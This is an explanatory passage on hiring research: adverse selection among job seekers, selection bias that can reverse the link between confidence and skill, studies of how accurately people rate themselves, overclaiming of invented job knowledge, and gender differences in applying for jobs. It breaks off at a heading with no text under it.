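*You Are Not Hiring the Top 1%*, a post on LessWrong, extends the argument to fiction publishers. A good story stops circulating when a publisher accepts it, while a bad one goes on to the next publisher. The stories editors see are therefore worse on average than the stories writers produce. The post suggests that university admissions and grant proposals may work the same way. LessWrong also has a reference entry for the idea, *The Top 1% Fallacy*.

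The post adds a claim about confidence that Spolsky had not made. It suggests that editors disproportionately meet writers who are "so incompetent as to be unaware of their own incompetence" and too proud to take a hint. If so, the people who keep applying are overconfident as well as weak. This would matter a great deal for claim C, that applicants who rate themselves higher are less skilled, but the post offers no evidence for its suggestion.

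Readers pointed out several limits in the comments. People who keep failing eventually give up, especially in academia. Others improve, and one writer described editing each rejected story before resubmitting it. Selectors also make mistakes, so some of the people and papers they reject are good. Another reader suggested correcting for the bias by finding out how often someone has applied before.

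### Adverse selection among job seekers

Economists had been studying a similar problem, called adverse selection, for decades. It arises when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of the goods. George Akerlof's standard example, from 1970, is the used car. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and the price falls with it.

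Greenwald (1986), in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market*, applied this reasoning to people who change jobs. A firm knows more about its own workers than other firms do and tries hardest to keep the best, so job changers include a disproportionate number of less able people. Other firms, knowing this, offer job changers low wages, which discourages able people from moving. Unlike Spolsky's argument, this one does not require anyone to apply more than once.

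*Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) tests whether employers draw such conclusions. A firm that can choose whom to lay off will let its weakest workers go, and other employers will realise this. When a whole plant closes, good and bad workers all lose their jobs, so employers can't infer anything about a worker's ability from the job loss. If employers do reason this way, laid-off workers should earn less in their next job than similar workers from closed plants, even though the two groups earned the same before.

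They checked this in American surveys from 1984 and 1986 of men who had lost a job and found another. Among 1,179 white-collar workers, wages fell on average by 5.5 percentage points more after a layoff than after a plant closing, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The two groups had earned almost the same before losing their jobs. Blue-collar workers showed no such gap in their later wages, which makes sense because union agreements often require firms to lay people off by length of service.

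The gap also depended on how much time the old employer had to judge the worker. White-collar workers with at least two years in their old job earned about 8 per cent less after a layoff than after a plant closing, but there was no significant difference for those with less than two years. Laid-off workers also stayed unemployed about 25 per cent longer, though Gibbons and Katz attribute part of this to people waiting for their old employer to rehire them.

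These results concern how employers treat people after a layoff, since the surveys did not measure ability. *Displacement, Asymmetric Information, and Heterogeneous Human Capital* (Hu and Taber, 2011) used later surveys, up to 2008, and found that the prediction clearly held only for white men. White men in white-collar jobs lost about 6.5 per cent of their wages after plant closings and 9.3 per cent after layoffs. Black men lost more after plant closings (about 11 per cent) than after layoffs (about 3 per cent), although the sample contained only 280 of them. Hu and Taber still think that layoffs send a bad signal, but they also list other researchers' rival explanations, including that small firms tend to close while large firms, which often pay more, tend to lay people off.

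Research on job search supports a weaker form of adverse selection. *Job Search Behavior Among the Employed and Non‐Employed* (Faberman, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) found that employed people were at least three times as effective at searching as the unemployed and received better offers, so an employer may lose many of its best candidates to other firms. But an earlier version of the paper estimated that hidden differences between workers explained less than a third of the gap in wage offers left after adjusting for visible differences. Faberman and colleagues also found that searching while employed is common, so Spolsky's claim that the best people are "never on the market" is probably too strong.

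The programmer Dan Luu disputes that claim in *Hiring and the market for lemons*. Spolsky says that employers quickly recognise great developers. Luu replies that, if so, rival firms could offer them more money, and there would be no hidden information to drive adverse selection. Good people may also be the first to leave a failing company, because they have the most options. Some managers know less about their own staff than outsiders do. Luu describes a colleague who rescued two projects with unglamorous work while managers kept asking why he was so slow.

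Luu guesses that about 400 of 1,000 résumés come from solid developers, compared with Spolsky's 30. Both rely on personal experience, and they may mean different things by a good developer.

### When confident applicants are the weaker ones

Spolsky and the economists write about applicants' skill, not how applicants rate themselves. Even if they are right, they show only that applicants are weaker than people who do not apply, whereas Claim C requires a difference among applicants.

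Suppose 1,000 people might apply for a job. Of the 500 who are skilled, 300 rate themselves highly and 200 give themselves low ratings. Of the 500 who are unskilled, 200 rate themselves highly and 300 give themselves low ratings. Skilled people make up 60 per cent of the high raters and 40 per cent of the low raters, so claim C is false in this population, but it could be true among those who actually apply, depending on who they are.

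Suppose that applying depends only on self-rating, and that 60 per cent of high raters and 20 per cent of low raters apply. High raters then make up a larger share of the applicant pool than of the whole population, but the skilled still make up 60 per cent of the high raters and 40 per cent of the low raters in the pool.

**Applying depends only on skill.** This case is closest to Spolsky's argument. Suppose that 10 per cent of skilled people apply, because most have good jobs, and 60 per cent of unskilled people do. The pool is now much worse, and skilled people make up only 20 per cent of the high raters and 10 per cent of the low raters. But a high rater is still twice as likely to be skilled as a low rater, so Spolsky could be completely right about the résumés even if claim C is false.

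Suppose skilled people who rate themselves highly have better offers, so only 10 per cent of them apply. Skilled people who doubt themselves have not looked for anything better, and 40 per cent of them apply. So do 60 per cent of the unskilled people who rate themselves highly and 30 per cent of those who do not. Skilled people now make up 20 per cent of the high raters in the pool and 47 per cent of the low raters. Claim C is true in this pool, although nobody's self-rating or skill has changed.

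Suppose all 1,000 people apply, and the employer shortlists everyone who either submits good work or makes a confident impression. Only the unskilled people with low self-ratings are left out. On the shortlist, 60 per cent of the people who rate themselves highly are skilled, compared with 100 per cent of those who rate themselves low, because the low raters could get there only by being skilled.

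| Who is in the group | Skilled, high rating | Skilled, low rating | Unskilled, high rating | Unskilled, low rating | Skilled share of high raters | Skilled share of low raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 60% | 40% |
| Applying depends only on self-rating | 180 | 40 | 120 | 60 | 60% | 40% |
| Applying depends only on skill | 30 | 20 | 120 | 180 | 20% | 10% |
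| Skilled, confident people have better offers | 30 | 80 | 120 | 90 | 20% | 47% |
| Employer shortlists anyone skilled or confident | 300 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

All these numbers are invented. They show that the relation between self-rated skill and actual skill can reverse among applicants, but not how often it does.

### How strong the selection must be

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a general rule for how much selection a reversal takes. The rule uses the odds ratio, here the odds that a high rater is skilled divided by the odds that a low rater is. Among all 1,000 people, the odds are 300 to 200 for high raters and 200 to 300 for low raters, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.667 = 2.25. A value above 1 means high raters are more likely than low raters to be skilled, and a value below 1 means they are less likely.

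The odds ratio among applicants equals the odds ratio in the population multiplied by

(rate for skilled high raters × rate for unskilled low raters) / (rate for skilled low raters × rate for unskilled high raters)

where each rate is the share of that group who apply. If applying depends only on skill or only on self-rating, the rates cancel out and the multiplier is 1. In the example where skilled, confident people have better offers, it is (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.125, which brings the odds ratio down to 0.28.

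The relation reverses only if the multiplier is below 1/2.25, or about 0.44. If the other three groups apply at the same rates as before, that means fewer than about 36 per cent of skilled, confident people apply. A mild shortage of such people would make self-ratings less informative without reversing the relation.

The relation also doesn't reverse just because skill and confidence each discourage people from applying. Suppose that 80 per cent of unskilled low raters apply, that being skilled halves a person's chance of applying, and that a high self-rating halves it again. The four rates are 20, 40, 40 and 80 per cent, and the multiplier is (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.4) = 1. For a reversal, people who are both skilled and confident must be even less likely to apply than these two separate effects would make them. That might happen if employers compete for skilled people who present themselves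 well.

Selection can also make confidence a better guide to skill. Jiang and Ding note that in Joseph Berkson's original examples, two unrelated diseases became positively associated among hospital patients. In hiring, a demanding test at the application stage might deter mainly weak people who overrate themselves. The multiplier would then rise above 1, and confident applicants would be more likely to be skilled.

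### Selection-induced correlation

The shortlist is an example of selection-induced correlation, in which two traits become related within a group because both affect who gets into it. Statisticians also call this Berkson's paradox or collider bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues warn in *Collider scope* (2017) that it can distort associations in large health studies, because the participants are not a random sample.

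*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits people who are good at academic work, sport or both. A student there who is bad at sport must be good at academic work. The two abilities are therefore negatively correlated among students, even if they are unrelated among applicants.

Programmers have debated a similar case at Google. According to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), a team there built a model of employee performance in the mid-2000s and found that taking part in programming competitions predicted worse performance. Google's Peter Norvig mentioned the result in a talk, and many people concluded that competition programmers make bad colleagues.

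*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) shows by simulation how hiring could produce this negative correlation. It assumes that competition skill and job ability have a slight positive correlation. If a company hires purely on job ability, the correlation among the people it hires is almost 0.2. If it gives too much weight to competitions, the correlation among them becomes negative, because some people are hired for their competition skill despite being weaker at the job. *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) shows that a negative correlation can also appear among candidates when the two traits are unrelated in the population.

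The reasoning is correct, but it was not needed to explain Google's result. Norvig later explained that the correlation came from a small data set and disappeared when Google collected more data. A plausible explanation based on selection is therefore not evidence that selection occurred.

The same thing could happen with confidence. An employer that is too easily impressed by confident candidates may find that its confident employees are weaker than its modest ones. The remedy is to give confidence less weight when hiring, not to count it against people. In the shortlist example, the confident applicants were more likely to be skilled than the modest ones until the employer removed the 300 unskilled modest applicants.

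Real shortlists are less clear-cut than the one in the example, so the effect is smaller. Suppose an employer shortlists 90 per cent of skilled high raters, 50 per cent of each mixed group, and 10 per cent of unskilled low raters. Skilled people then make up 73 per cent of the high raters on the shortlist and 77 per cent of the low raters, so the relation is slightly reversed. If the highest and lowest rates are 80 and 20 per cent instead, the shares are about 71 and 63 per cent, and there is no reversal.

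### What an employer would have to measure

An employer could check claim C in its own applicant pool by asking every applicant for a self-rating and giving them all the same test before rejecting anyone. If those with higher self-ratings do worse, the claim is true in that pool, whatever the reason.

Finding the reason requires data on people who did not apply. Researchers could test a whole graduating class, collect self-ratings, and record each person's job applications and offers over the next year. If applying depends only on self-rating, skilled and unskilled people with the same self-rating will apply equally often. If better offers keep skilled, confident people away, they will apply less often than skilled people who doubt themselves, and they will have more other offers. Researchers need the record of offers because people may also stay away for other reasons, such as disliking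 the employer.

To detect an effect of shortlisting, the employer needs test results for the people it turned down. If confident people score higher among all applicants but lower on the shortlist, the shortlisting has reversed the relation. An employer that tests only the people it interviews cannot make this comparison, but it could also test a few rejected applicants chosen at random.

Research on adverse selection cannot show whether skilled, confident people are especially scarce among applicants, because Greenwald's theory and the wage surveys cover ability and job loss but not how workers rated themselves. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory contests such as the one run by Cain and colleagues, where the people who stayed out were weaker and less confident than those who competed. But those participants had no outside job offers, which cause the reversal in the example.

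## Job applicants and programmers whose self-ratings were checked

Researchers who have compared self-rated and measured skill at work have mostly found that people who rate themselves higher are slightly more skilled. They have rarely found the reverse, though self-selection can produce it in an applicant pool. But few of these researchers studied job applicants, who have a reason to exaggerate.

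### What the average correlations imply

In 1982, Mabe and West combined 267 correlations between people's ratings of their own ability and measures of their performance, taken from 55 psychology studies. The average correlation was 0.29. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), Zell and Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, covering schoolwork, medicine, sport, languages and jobs. The average was again 0.29, and all 22 results were positive. The six meta-analyses of skills at work averaged 0.26.

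Research on intelligence has found similar correlations. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) found a correlation of 0.33 between self-rated and tested ability across 41 studies. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) found 0.30 across 115 samples with 36,833 people. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis of estimates on many kinds of task, found 0.32.

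To see what such a correlation is worth to an employer, take two people at random and guess that the one with the higher self-rating is more skilled. If self-ratings and skill both follow a bell curve, the chance of guessing correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and arcsin gives an angle in radians. The chance is 50 per cent when r is 0 and 100 per cent when r is 1. The table applies the formula to several averages.

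| What people rated | Average correlation | Chance that the person with the higher self-rating is more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability | 0.18 | 56% |
| Skills at work | 0.26 | 58% |
| A specific ability | 0.28 | 59% |
| All abilities together | 0.29 | 59% |
| Language skills | 0.47 | 65% |

The figure for language skills comes from *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which combined 67 studies, and the others come from Zell and Krizan. People judge their foreign-language skills more accurately, probably because they get constant feedback when they speak.

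The correlations behind these averages vary widely. Mabe and West's had a standard deviation of 0.25, so if they followed a bell curve, about one in eight was below zero. Patzl and colleagues note that earlier studies of intelligence found correlations from −0.25 to 0.85. Some of this spread is chance, because small samples give erratic results. A manager who notices that the most confident people in a team of ten are the weakest may be right about that team, but a group that small is weak evidence about applicants in general.

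The wording of the question may also matter. Specific questions produced higher correlations than broad ones in Zell and Krizan's data, which suggests an employer should ask about, say, writing database queries rather than "technical ability". Freund and Kasten found that people judged their intelligence more accurately when the question named a clear comparison group. Patzl and colleagues, who had more data, did not find that the type of rating scale made a difference, so the benefit of naming a comparison group is less certain.

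Zell and Krizan point out that a correlation cannot show whether people overrate or underrate themselves. This limitation matters for claims A and B, but not for claim C, that applicants who rate themselves higher are less skilled. Claim C requires only a negative correlation, and the average correlations are all positive.

Most of the people behind these averages had little to gain from a high self-rating. George (1988), in *An Evaluation of Self-Assessment for Personnel Selection in New Zealand*, tested self-ratings on real applicants by asking 69 organisations to add them to their selection procedures. Fourteen did so, and four produced enough data to analyse: an electronics factory, a food processing company, a nursing course and a government department. Self-ratings predicted later performance poorly. George blamed the pressure on applicants to present themselves well, and thought they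 would judge themselves more accurately if employers treated them as partners in the decision. The study did not test that idea, and it offers no evidence that the applicants with the highest self-ratings were the worst.

### Applicants who claimed experience of things that do not exist

An employer can detect some exaggeration by asking applicants about tasks that don't exist. Anderson, Warner and Spencer did this in a 1984 study of "inflation bias" in the self-assessments that employers use for selection. They mixed invented tasks with real ones and looked at who claimed experience of the invented ones. A typical invented task is "matrixing solvency files", which sounds like office work but means nothing. In *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019) summarise the result by saying that people who claimed the invented tasks did worse on objective performance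 tests. The negative relation is between skill and false claims, rather than between skill and self-ratings in general.

*They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2009) examined 17,368 real candidates for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. The candidates answered 88 questions about their background, such as how far they had played a key role in settling team disagreements. They also took multiple-choice tests of job knowledge and verbal ability.

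Three extra questions were about made-up things: a government form called INTL-453, the "Wentzel Technique" for solving budget problems, and "Johnson's Dyadic Approach" to avoiding conflict in teams. Although the employer had warned candidates that it might verify their answers and reject anyone who lied, 24 per cent claimed experience of at least one of the three.

The table compares candidates by how many of the three invented items they claimed. All scores are on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The background score leaves out the invented items and is higher when candidates describe their experience more favourably.

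| Inventions claimed | Candidates | Background score | Job knowledge | Verbal ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,212 | 98.9 | 100.9 | 101.1 |
| One | 2,830 | 102.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Two | 1,217 | 105.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Three | 109 | 108.2 | 89.4 | 83.6 |

From the top row to the bottom, candidates' descriptions of themselves become more favourable while their test scores fall. This is the best evidence from real applicants for claim C. Yet across all 17,368 candidates, the background score still correlated positively with job knowledge (0.15) and verbal ability (0.18).

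Both results are true because candidates also differ within each row. In every row, those who described themselves more favourably tended to score higher on the tests. Three-quarters of the candidates are in the top row, so the pattern there largely determines the overall result. The differences between the rows lower the overall correlation with job knowledge only from about 0.19 to 0.15.

An employer would therefore have been right to distrust the candidates who claimed to use the Wentzel Technique, but not everyone with an impressive background score. The correlations are low partly because the two measures cover different things. Someone can be good at settling disagreements without knowing much about economics or geography, so a mismatch between the scores does not prove that a candidate exaggerated.

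Levashina and colleagues also argue that clever candidates exaggerate less often but more effectively. This is plausible, but their evidence only partly supports it. The correlation between background scores and job knowledge rose from 0.17 among candidates who claimed no inventions to 0.40 among those who claimed all three, and the correlation with verbal ability rose from 0.20 to 0.39. However, verbal scores were much more spread out among the false claimers, which tends to raise a correlation. When the researchers used a regression instead, the change for job knowledge remained, but they found no significant change for verbal ability.

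### Honest mistakes and deliberate exaggeration

People who falsely claim knowledge are not necessarily lying. In experiments by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, people who felt knowledgeable claimed to recognise invented terms even after being warned that some were fictitious. A candidate who has often calmed down two quarrelling colleagues might honestly think that this is what Johnson's Dyadic Approach means.

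The answers fit either explanation. Only 2 per cent of candidates claimed to have used the numbered form, while 21 per cent claimed to have used Johnson's approach. Liars might avoid a claim that an employer can easily check, but honest people are also less likely to misremember a specific form than a vaguely described method.

Candidates who said they had used the Wentzel Technique had to give details, and Levashina and colleagues read 50 answers from people who claimed to use it often or very often. Of these, 44 per cent left the explanation blank, although they had filled in explanations for real items on the same page. Another 14 per cent indicated that they did not know the technique, including one who wrote, "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often". These people can hardly have had a clear memory of using it, though the last answer looks more like reckless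 optimism than a deliberate lie.

Dunlop and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate exaggeration among 519 real applicants for firefighting jobs in Western Australia. The applicants rated their knowledge of a list of firefighting topics, some of which were invented. The researchers calculated how readily each applicant claimed knowledge, whether or not the topic existed, and called this tendency overclaiming.

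Applicants who overclaimed more also gave more answers at the flattering end of the scale in a personality questionnaire (a correlation of 0.23) and more implausibly virtuous answers (0.24). Among the 134 who reached an interview, those who overclaimed more also promoted and ingratiated themselves more, according to the interviewers (0.21). Applicants who overclaimed more described themselves as slightly more honest and humble (0.10). All these correlations are weak. The study did not compare overclaiming with a separate test of skill, so it cannot show whether the applicants who overclaimed were better or worse firefighters.

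The researchers' next experiment separates honest mistakes from deliberate exaggeration more clearly, because the same 252 volunteers answered twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying for a job as an accounts clerk. They overclaimed more when they imagined applying, especially on topics relevant to the job. Their knowledge could not have changed between the two sets of answers, so the increase must come from how they wanted to appear.

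The experiment also measured how much people improved their personality answers for the imaginary employer. Those who improved them most also overclaimed more job knowledge when applying (a correlation of 0.39). Overclaiming under honest instructions was unrelated to how much people improved their answers (−0.02). So people who overclaim when they have nothing to gain are not necessarily the ones who will exaggerate to get a job.

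Hoffmann, Diedenhofen and Müller (2022), in *The utility of overclaiming questionnaires depends on the fit between test content*, found a similar effect with 432 volunteers recruited at German universities. People claimed the most general knowledge when they imagined applying to be a science journalist, less when they imagined applying to be a psychotherapist, and the least when they answered honestly.

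If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, an employer could still rank them correctly. Self-ratings become less useful when some applicants exaggerate more than others, and the ranking could reverse if weak applicants exaggerated much more. Levashina and colleagues found that weaker candidates made more false claims, but not enough to reverse the overall relation between self-ratings and actual skill.

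### A programming test for 104 developers

Self-ratings are easier to check in programming because a program either works or it doesn't. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, studied 104 professional developers at two companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. They were employees taking part in a paid study, not applicants. The developers rated their own skill from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), estimated how long nine tasks would take, and then completed the five smaller ones as a test. Two of the three researchers had a financial interest in the company that owned the testing tool.

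The table groups the developers into quarters by test score and shows their average self-ratings and estimates.

| Quarter by test score | Self-rated programming skill | Self-rated skill in Java | Estimate for a larger task | Estimate for a smaller task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.3 | 3.4 | 43 hours | 278 minutes |
| Second | 3.3 | 3.4 | 95 hours | 143 minutes |
| Third | 3.5 | 3.8 | 107 hours | 128 minutes |
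| Highest | 4.0 | 4.2 | 66 hours | 112 minutes |

Self-ratings rose with skill. The correlation with test scores was 0.29 for programming in general and 0.27 for Java, the language of the test. When two developers gave different ratings of their general skill, the one with the higher rating had the better score 65 per cent of the time. (This is higher than the formula above gives for a correlation of 0.29, mainly because it leaves out pairs who gave themselves the same rating.)

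The companies' own grading of developers as junior, intermediate or senior predicted test scores no better than self-ratings did. Its correlation with the scores was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero, and 26 per cent of the senior developers scored in the lowest quarter. Years of experience did about as well as self-ratings, with a correlation of 0.28.

The lowest-scoring quarter of developers rated themselves no higher than the second quarter and well below the highest. Jørgensen and colleagues nevertheless describe their data as showing that low skill goes with higher self-ratings, based on a smoothed curve in which self-rated Java skill rises again among the very lowest scorers. That rise occurs at scores below −1, and the cut-off for the bottom quarter was −0.88, so it involves fewer than 26 people. The curve may be a sign of a small group of weak and confident developers,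 but it does not support claim C for the sample.

The time estimates come closer to matching the popular belief. For the larger tasks of building whole systems, the weakest developers gave the lowest estimates on average. Depending on the task, a client who chose among the lowest quarter of estimates would have picked one of the weakest developers 32 to 55 per cent of the time and one of the strongest 17 to 32 per cent of the time.

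This result is a reason to be wary of hiring the person who promises to finish soonest, but it doesn't show a steady inverse relation. The strongest developers gave lower estimates than the two middle groups, and none of the four larger tasks showed a significant correlation between estimates and skill. Nobody in the study carried out these tasks, so the researchers had to compare the estimates with other developers' times or estimates.

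For the smaller tasks, the weakest developers were the most pessimistic. One task was to add a function to a program for a coffee vending machine. Developers in the lowest quarter expected it to take 293 minutes on average, but those who solved it typically needed 16. The task came with 310 lines of code and looked harder than it was. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that weak developers have trouble judging how hard a task is, which can make them too optimistic or too pessimistic.

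### What programmers leave off their profiles

In *Missing Women in Tech*, Murciano-Goroff (2021) compared what programmers said about themselves with programs they had written, using 170,886 profiles from an American recruiting platform. People listed their skills on these profiles, and the platform separately searched for code they had published online. Recruiters could approach these people, but many of them were not looking for a job.

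Women were 11 per cent less likely than men to list a programming language in which they had published code. The gap remained after adjustments for education, occupation and experience in the language, and Murciano-Goroff attributes it to differences in how women and men assess their own skills.

Recruiters paid close attention to these lists, although nobody had verified them. Listed skills were among the most important predictors of whether a recruiter saved a profile to contact the person. Recruiters did not seem to allow for women's greater reluctance to list skills, and were about 6 per cent less likely to show interest in a woman than in a man with comparable qualifications.

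The comparison covers only languages that people had demonstrably used, so it can show modesty but not false claims. It is also hard to tell whether any individual was being modest, because fewer than half of the people in the sample had listed any skills, and an empty list may just mean that someone did not finish the form. The study shows that capable people can go unnoticed because of what they leave out, but not that people who list fewer skills are better programmers.

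*The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, by Christine Exley and Judd Kessler, reports a similar difference between women and men in experiments with online workers rather than job applicants. Participants took a math and science test, then described their performance to a potential employer within the experiment. Women and men did equally well, but on a scale from 0 to 100, women rated their agreement with "I performed well on the test" at 46 on average and men at 61. A gap remained even when participants knew their exact score and how it compared with other people's.

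This last result means that people can describe the same performance differently without misjudging it. One person who gets 12 questions out of 20 right may call that good, and another may call it mediocre. An employer who compares their descriptions will see a difference in confidence, although the two are equally skilled. This makes self-ratings a poorer guide to skill and puts equally able women at a disadvantage, but it does not produce an inverse relation between self-ratings and skill.

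Interviewing.io, a company that runs anonymous practice interviews for programmers, has published an analysis of its own data. It compared programmers' ratings of their performance after each interview with their interviewers' ratings. The two were positively but weakly related, and some people who had done well thought they had failed. The programmers had volunteered to practise, and an interviewer's opinion is an imperfect measure of skill.

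### A self-rating compared with a work sample

With a correlation of 0.29, a high self-rating is only weak evidence that an applicant is skilled. An employer who always chose the less confident of two applicants would pick the more skilled one only 41 per cent of the time, less often than by tossing a coin.

That correlation may overstate the accuracy of real applicants' self-ratings, because real applicants have more reason to exaggerate. In the study of government candidates, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.18. With correlations that low, the candidate with the more favourable background score would have had the better test score in about 55 per cent of pairs.

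In a work sample, applicants do a piece of the job. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) put the average correlation between work samples and job performance at 0.54. At that correlation, the person with the better work sample will be the better performer in 68 per cent of pairs. A 2005 meta-analysis by Roth, Bobko and McFarland lowered the estimate to about 0.33, or 61 per cent of pairs, which looks only slightly better than a self-rating.

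The comparison is slightly unfair to work samples, because researchers judge them by how well they predict job performance, which also depends on effort, colleagues and luck, but often check self-ratings against a short test of the same ability. Work samples are also much harder to inflate, since anyone can tick "expert" but an applicant has to know how to program to produce a working program. When the two disagree, an employer has good reason to trust the work sample, whether the applicant seems boastful or modest.

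Employers who cannot test every applicant can ask for details about the skills applicants claim, which takes little effort and gives the employer something to check. In Levashina and colleagues' study, candidates claimed the Wentzel Technique, which required a written explanation, less than half as often as Johnson's approach, which did not, though the two items also differed in other ways.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest asking applicants for a time estimate on a task that looks complicated but is simple. On one such task, writing tests for a program that listed the contents of a directory, the developer with the lower estimate was the more skilled in 70 per cent of pairs, a better result than any self-rating in the study gave. But the developers did not know that their estimates would be used to measure skill, and the researchers warn that people who did know might change their answers.

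## Qualified people who do not apply, and trials that changed who applied

No data support the widespread belief that men apply for a job when they meet 60 per cent of the requirements and women only when they meet 100 per cent. However, later trials found that some able people do not apply for jobs they could get, and that employers can change who applies.

### The 60 and 100 per cent claim

The claim appears in two popular books about women's careers, Sheryl Sandberg's *Lean In* and *The Confidence Code*. Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022) report in *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* that the claim comes from an internal Hewlett Packard document, and that a journalist found no figures in the document to support it.

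They also cite data from the networking site LinkedIn, where women and men looked at similar numbers of job adverts but women were less likely to apply, especially for jobs more senior than their own. When women did apply, they were more likely than men to be successful. This may be because women wait until they are better qualified, but they may also have less time to spend on applications or need a job closer to home. To find out, researchers have to compare women and men with the same qualifications.

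Nicks and colleagues at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation, made this comparison with 10,468 people who had recently looked for work or expected to do so soon. Each person read an advert for an imaginary job that called for leadership, communication, teamwork, problem-solving and time management. They rated how likely they were to apply on a scale from 1 to 7, and said how well they met the requirements. They then went through a list of 70 relevant experiences, and the researchers counted how many each person had had more than rarely.

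Men were slightly more willing to apply than women with similar experience. Among people who answered 6 or 7, the men had 52.1 per cent of the listed experiences and the women had 55.7. The gap is 3.6 points, compared with 40 points in the popular claim. These figures appear to be averages for everyone who would apply, not the minimum that people thought they needed.

The difference between women and men appeared only among people with less than the median experience. In that half, men rated themselves higher than women did on meeting the requirements as a whole. In the more experienced half, women and men rated themselves about equally and were equally willing to apply, so the trial gives no sign that well-qualified women hold back from applying more than well-qualified men.

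Nicks and colleagues could not tell whether the less experienced men overrated themselves or the women underrated themselves. They suspect male overconfidence, because experience predicted willingness to apply better among women than among men. Women rated themselves slightly higher than men did on the individual requirements, but lower on the requirements as a whole. The researchers therefore suggest prompting applicants to consider each requirement in turn.

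The trial has two important limits. Participants reported their own experiences, although the questions were specific. The job was also imaginary, so people could say they would apply without taking the time to fill in an application or risking rejection.

### Doubts about ability and doubts about the bar

Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, describe the decision to apply with a simple formula. A person who is neither attracted nor put off by risk will apply if

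P × A₁ + (1 − P) × A₀ − c ≥ A

Here P is the person's estimate of their chance of getting the job, A₁ is the value of getting it, A₀ is the value of applying and failing, c is the burden of applying, and A is the value of not applying. P depends on how far the person rates their skill above what they think the job requires.

A qualified person can therefore decide not to apply either because they underestimate their own skill or because they overestimate what the job requires. Suppose a job needs someone at the 75th percentile of skill, and Amir and Beth are both at the 80th. Amir thinks he is at the 70th. Beth judges her own skill correctly but thinks the job needs someone at the 85th. If the advert states the true requirement, Beth will apply but Amir still will not, because he thinks he falls short of it.

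Coffman and colleagues looked for both kinds of doubt among 1,502 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers took a test and could then apply for promotion to a better-paid second round. Ten employers had already said which test scores they would accept, so one worker's application did not affect another's chances. On average, women estimated their chance of promotion if they applied at 39 per cent, and men estimated theirs at 48 per cent.

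The men had done better on the test, but a gap of 7 points remained between women and men with the same score. Adjusting for people's guesses of their own scores reduced the gap to 6 points, and adjusting for their guesses of their rank reduced it to 3. The researchers take the remainder as a sign that women thought the bar was higher, but they did not ask people where they thought the bar was. A single guess about one's score or rank is also an imprecise measure of self-confidence, so part of the remainder could come from doubts about ability.

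Half the workers read an extra sentence saying that most employers required a score above 10. Among qualified workers, this closed the gap between how women and men rated their chances. It had no clear effect on their willingness to apply, which did not differ significantly between women and men with the same score even without the sentence. Evidently, people can doubt their chances more than others do and still apply about as readily.

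Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the 60 and 100 per cent claim. In it, 196 people, mostly Harvard students, read real job adverts and said how well qualified they felt and what share of the requirements they met. Women and men who thought they met the same share felt equally well qualified. If women generally needed to meet every requirement before they felt ready, the women should have felt less qualified than the men.

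### Real applications on Upwork

The clearest sign of capable women holding back comes from a field experiment that Coffman and colleagues ran in 2017 on Upwork, a website where employers hire freelancers. They invited 1,083 freelancers to apply for one of two jobs. Both jobs involved about an hour of writing, but the intermediate job paid $70 and the expert job $150. All the freelancers had published a score on a test of management or analytical skills, and the researchers counted those who scored roughly in the top quarter as qualified for the expert job.

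One group of freelancers learned only that the employer wanted expertise, as shown by education, experience and test scores. In this group, 6 per cent of the qualified women applied for the expert job. The World Economic Forum's *Women are less likely to apply for jobs they want* puts the figure for the qualified men at 22 per cent. A second group read that most successful applicants would probably have a score above a stated level. A third group read that the employer invited people with that score to apply, and 29 per cent of its qualified women applied. The qualified men applied at about the same rate in all three groups.

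In the first group, unqualified women seem to have applied more often than qualified women. About 12 per cent of all the women applied for the expert job, which implies a rate of about 13 per cent among the unqualified. This is close to the popular idea that less able people are more likely to apply than able ones. The invitation reversed the order, as the rate among unqualified women fell to about 5 per cent.

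But only about 100 qualified women took part, roughly 33 in each group, so the 6 per cent is about two women and the 29 per cent about ten. Three more applications from qualified women in the first group would have removed the apparent reversal. The effect of the second message, which gave the score without an invitation, was too small to distinguish from chance. An invitation offers encouragement as well as information, so the experiment does not clearly separate doubts about the standard required from a wish to feel welcome.

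Coffman and Collis later registered a larger follow-up, *Whether to Apply: Fall 2021 Follow-up*, in which 2,243 people completed a screening task and could then apply for a basic or an expert job. Each combination of sex, qualification and message had at least 142 people. The published paper, *Whether to Apply* (2023), concludes that qualified women were significantly less likely to apply than similarly qualified men in fields associated with men. It also reports that clearer requirements increased applications from qualified women on Upwork and in a controlled experiment, while the effects on men were mixed.

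### Why the two sets of results may differ

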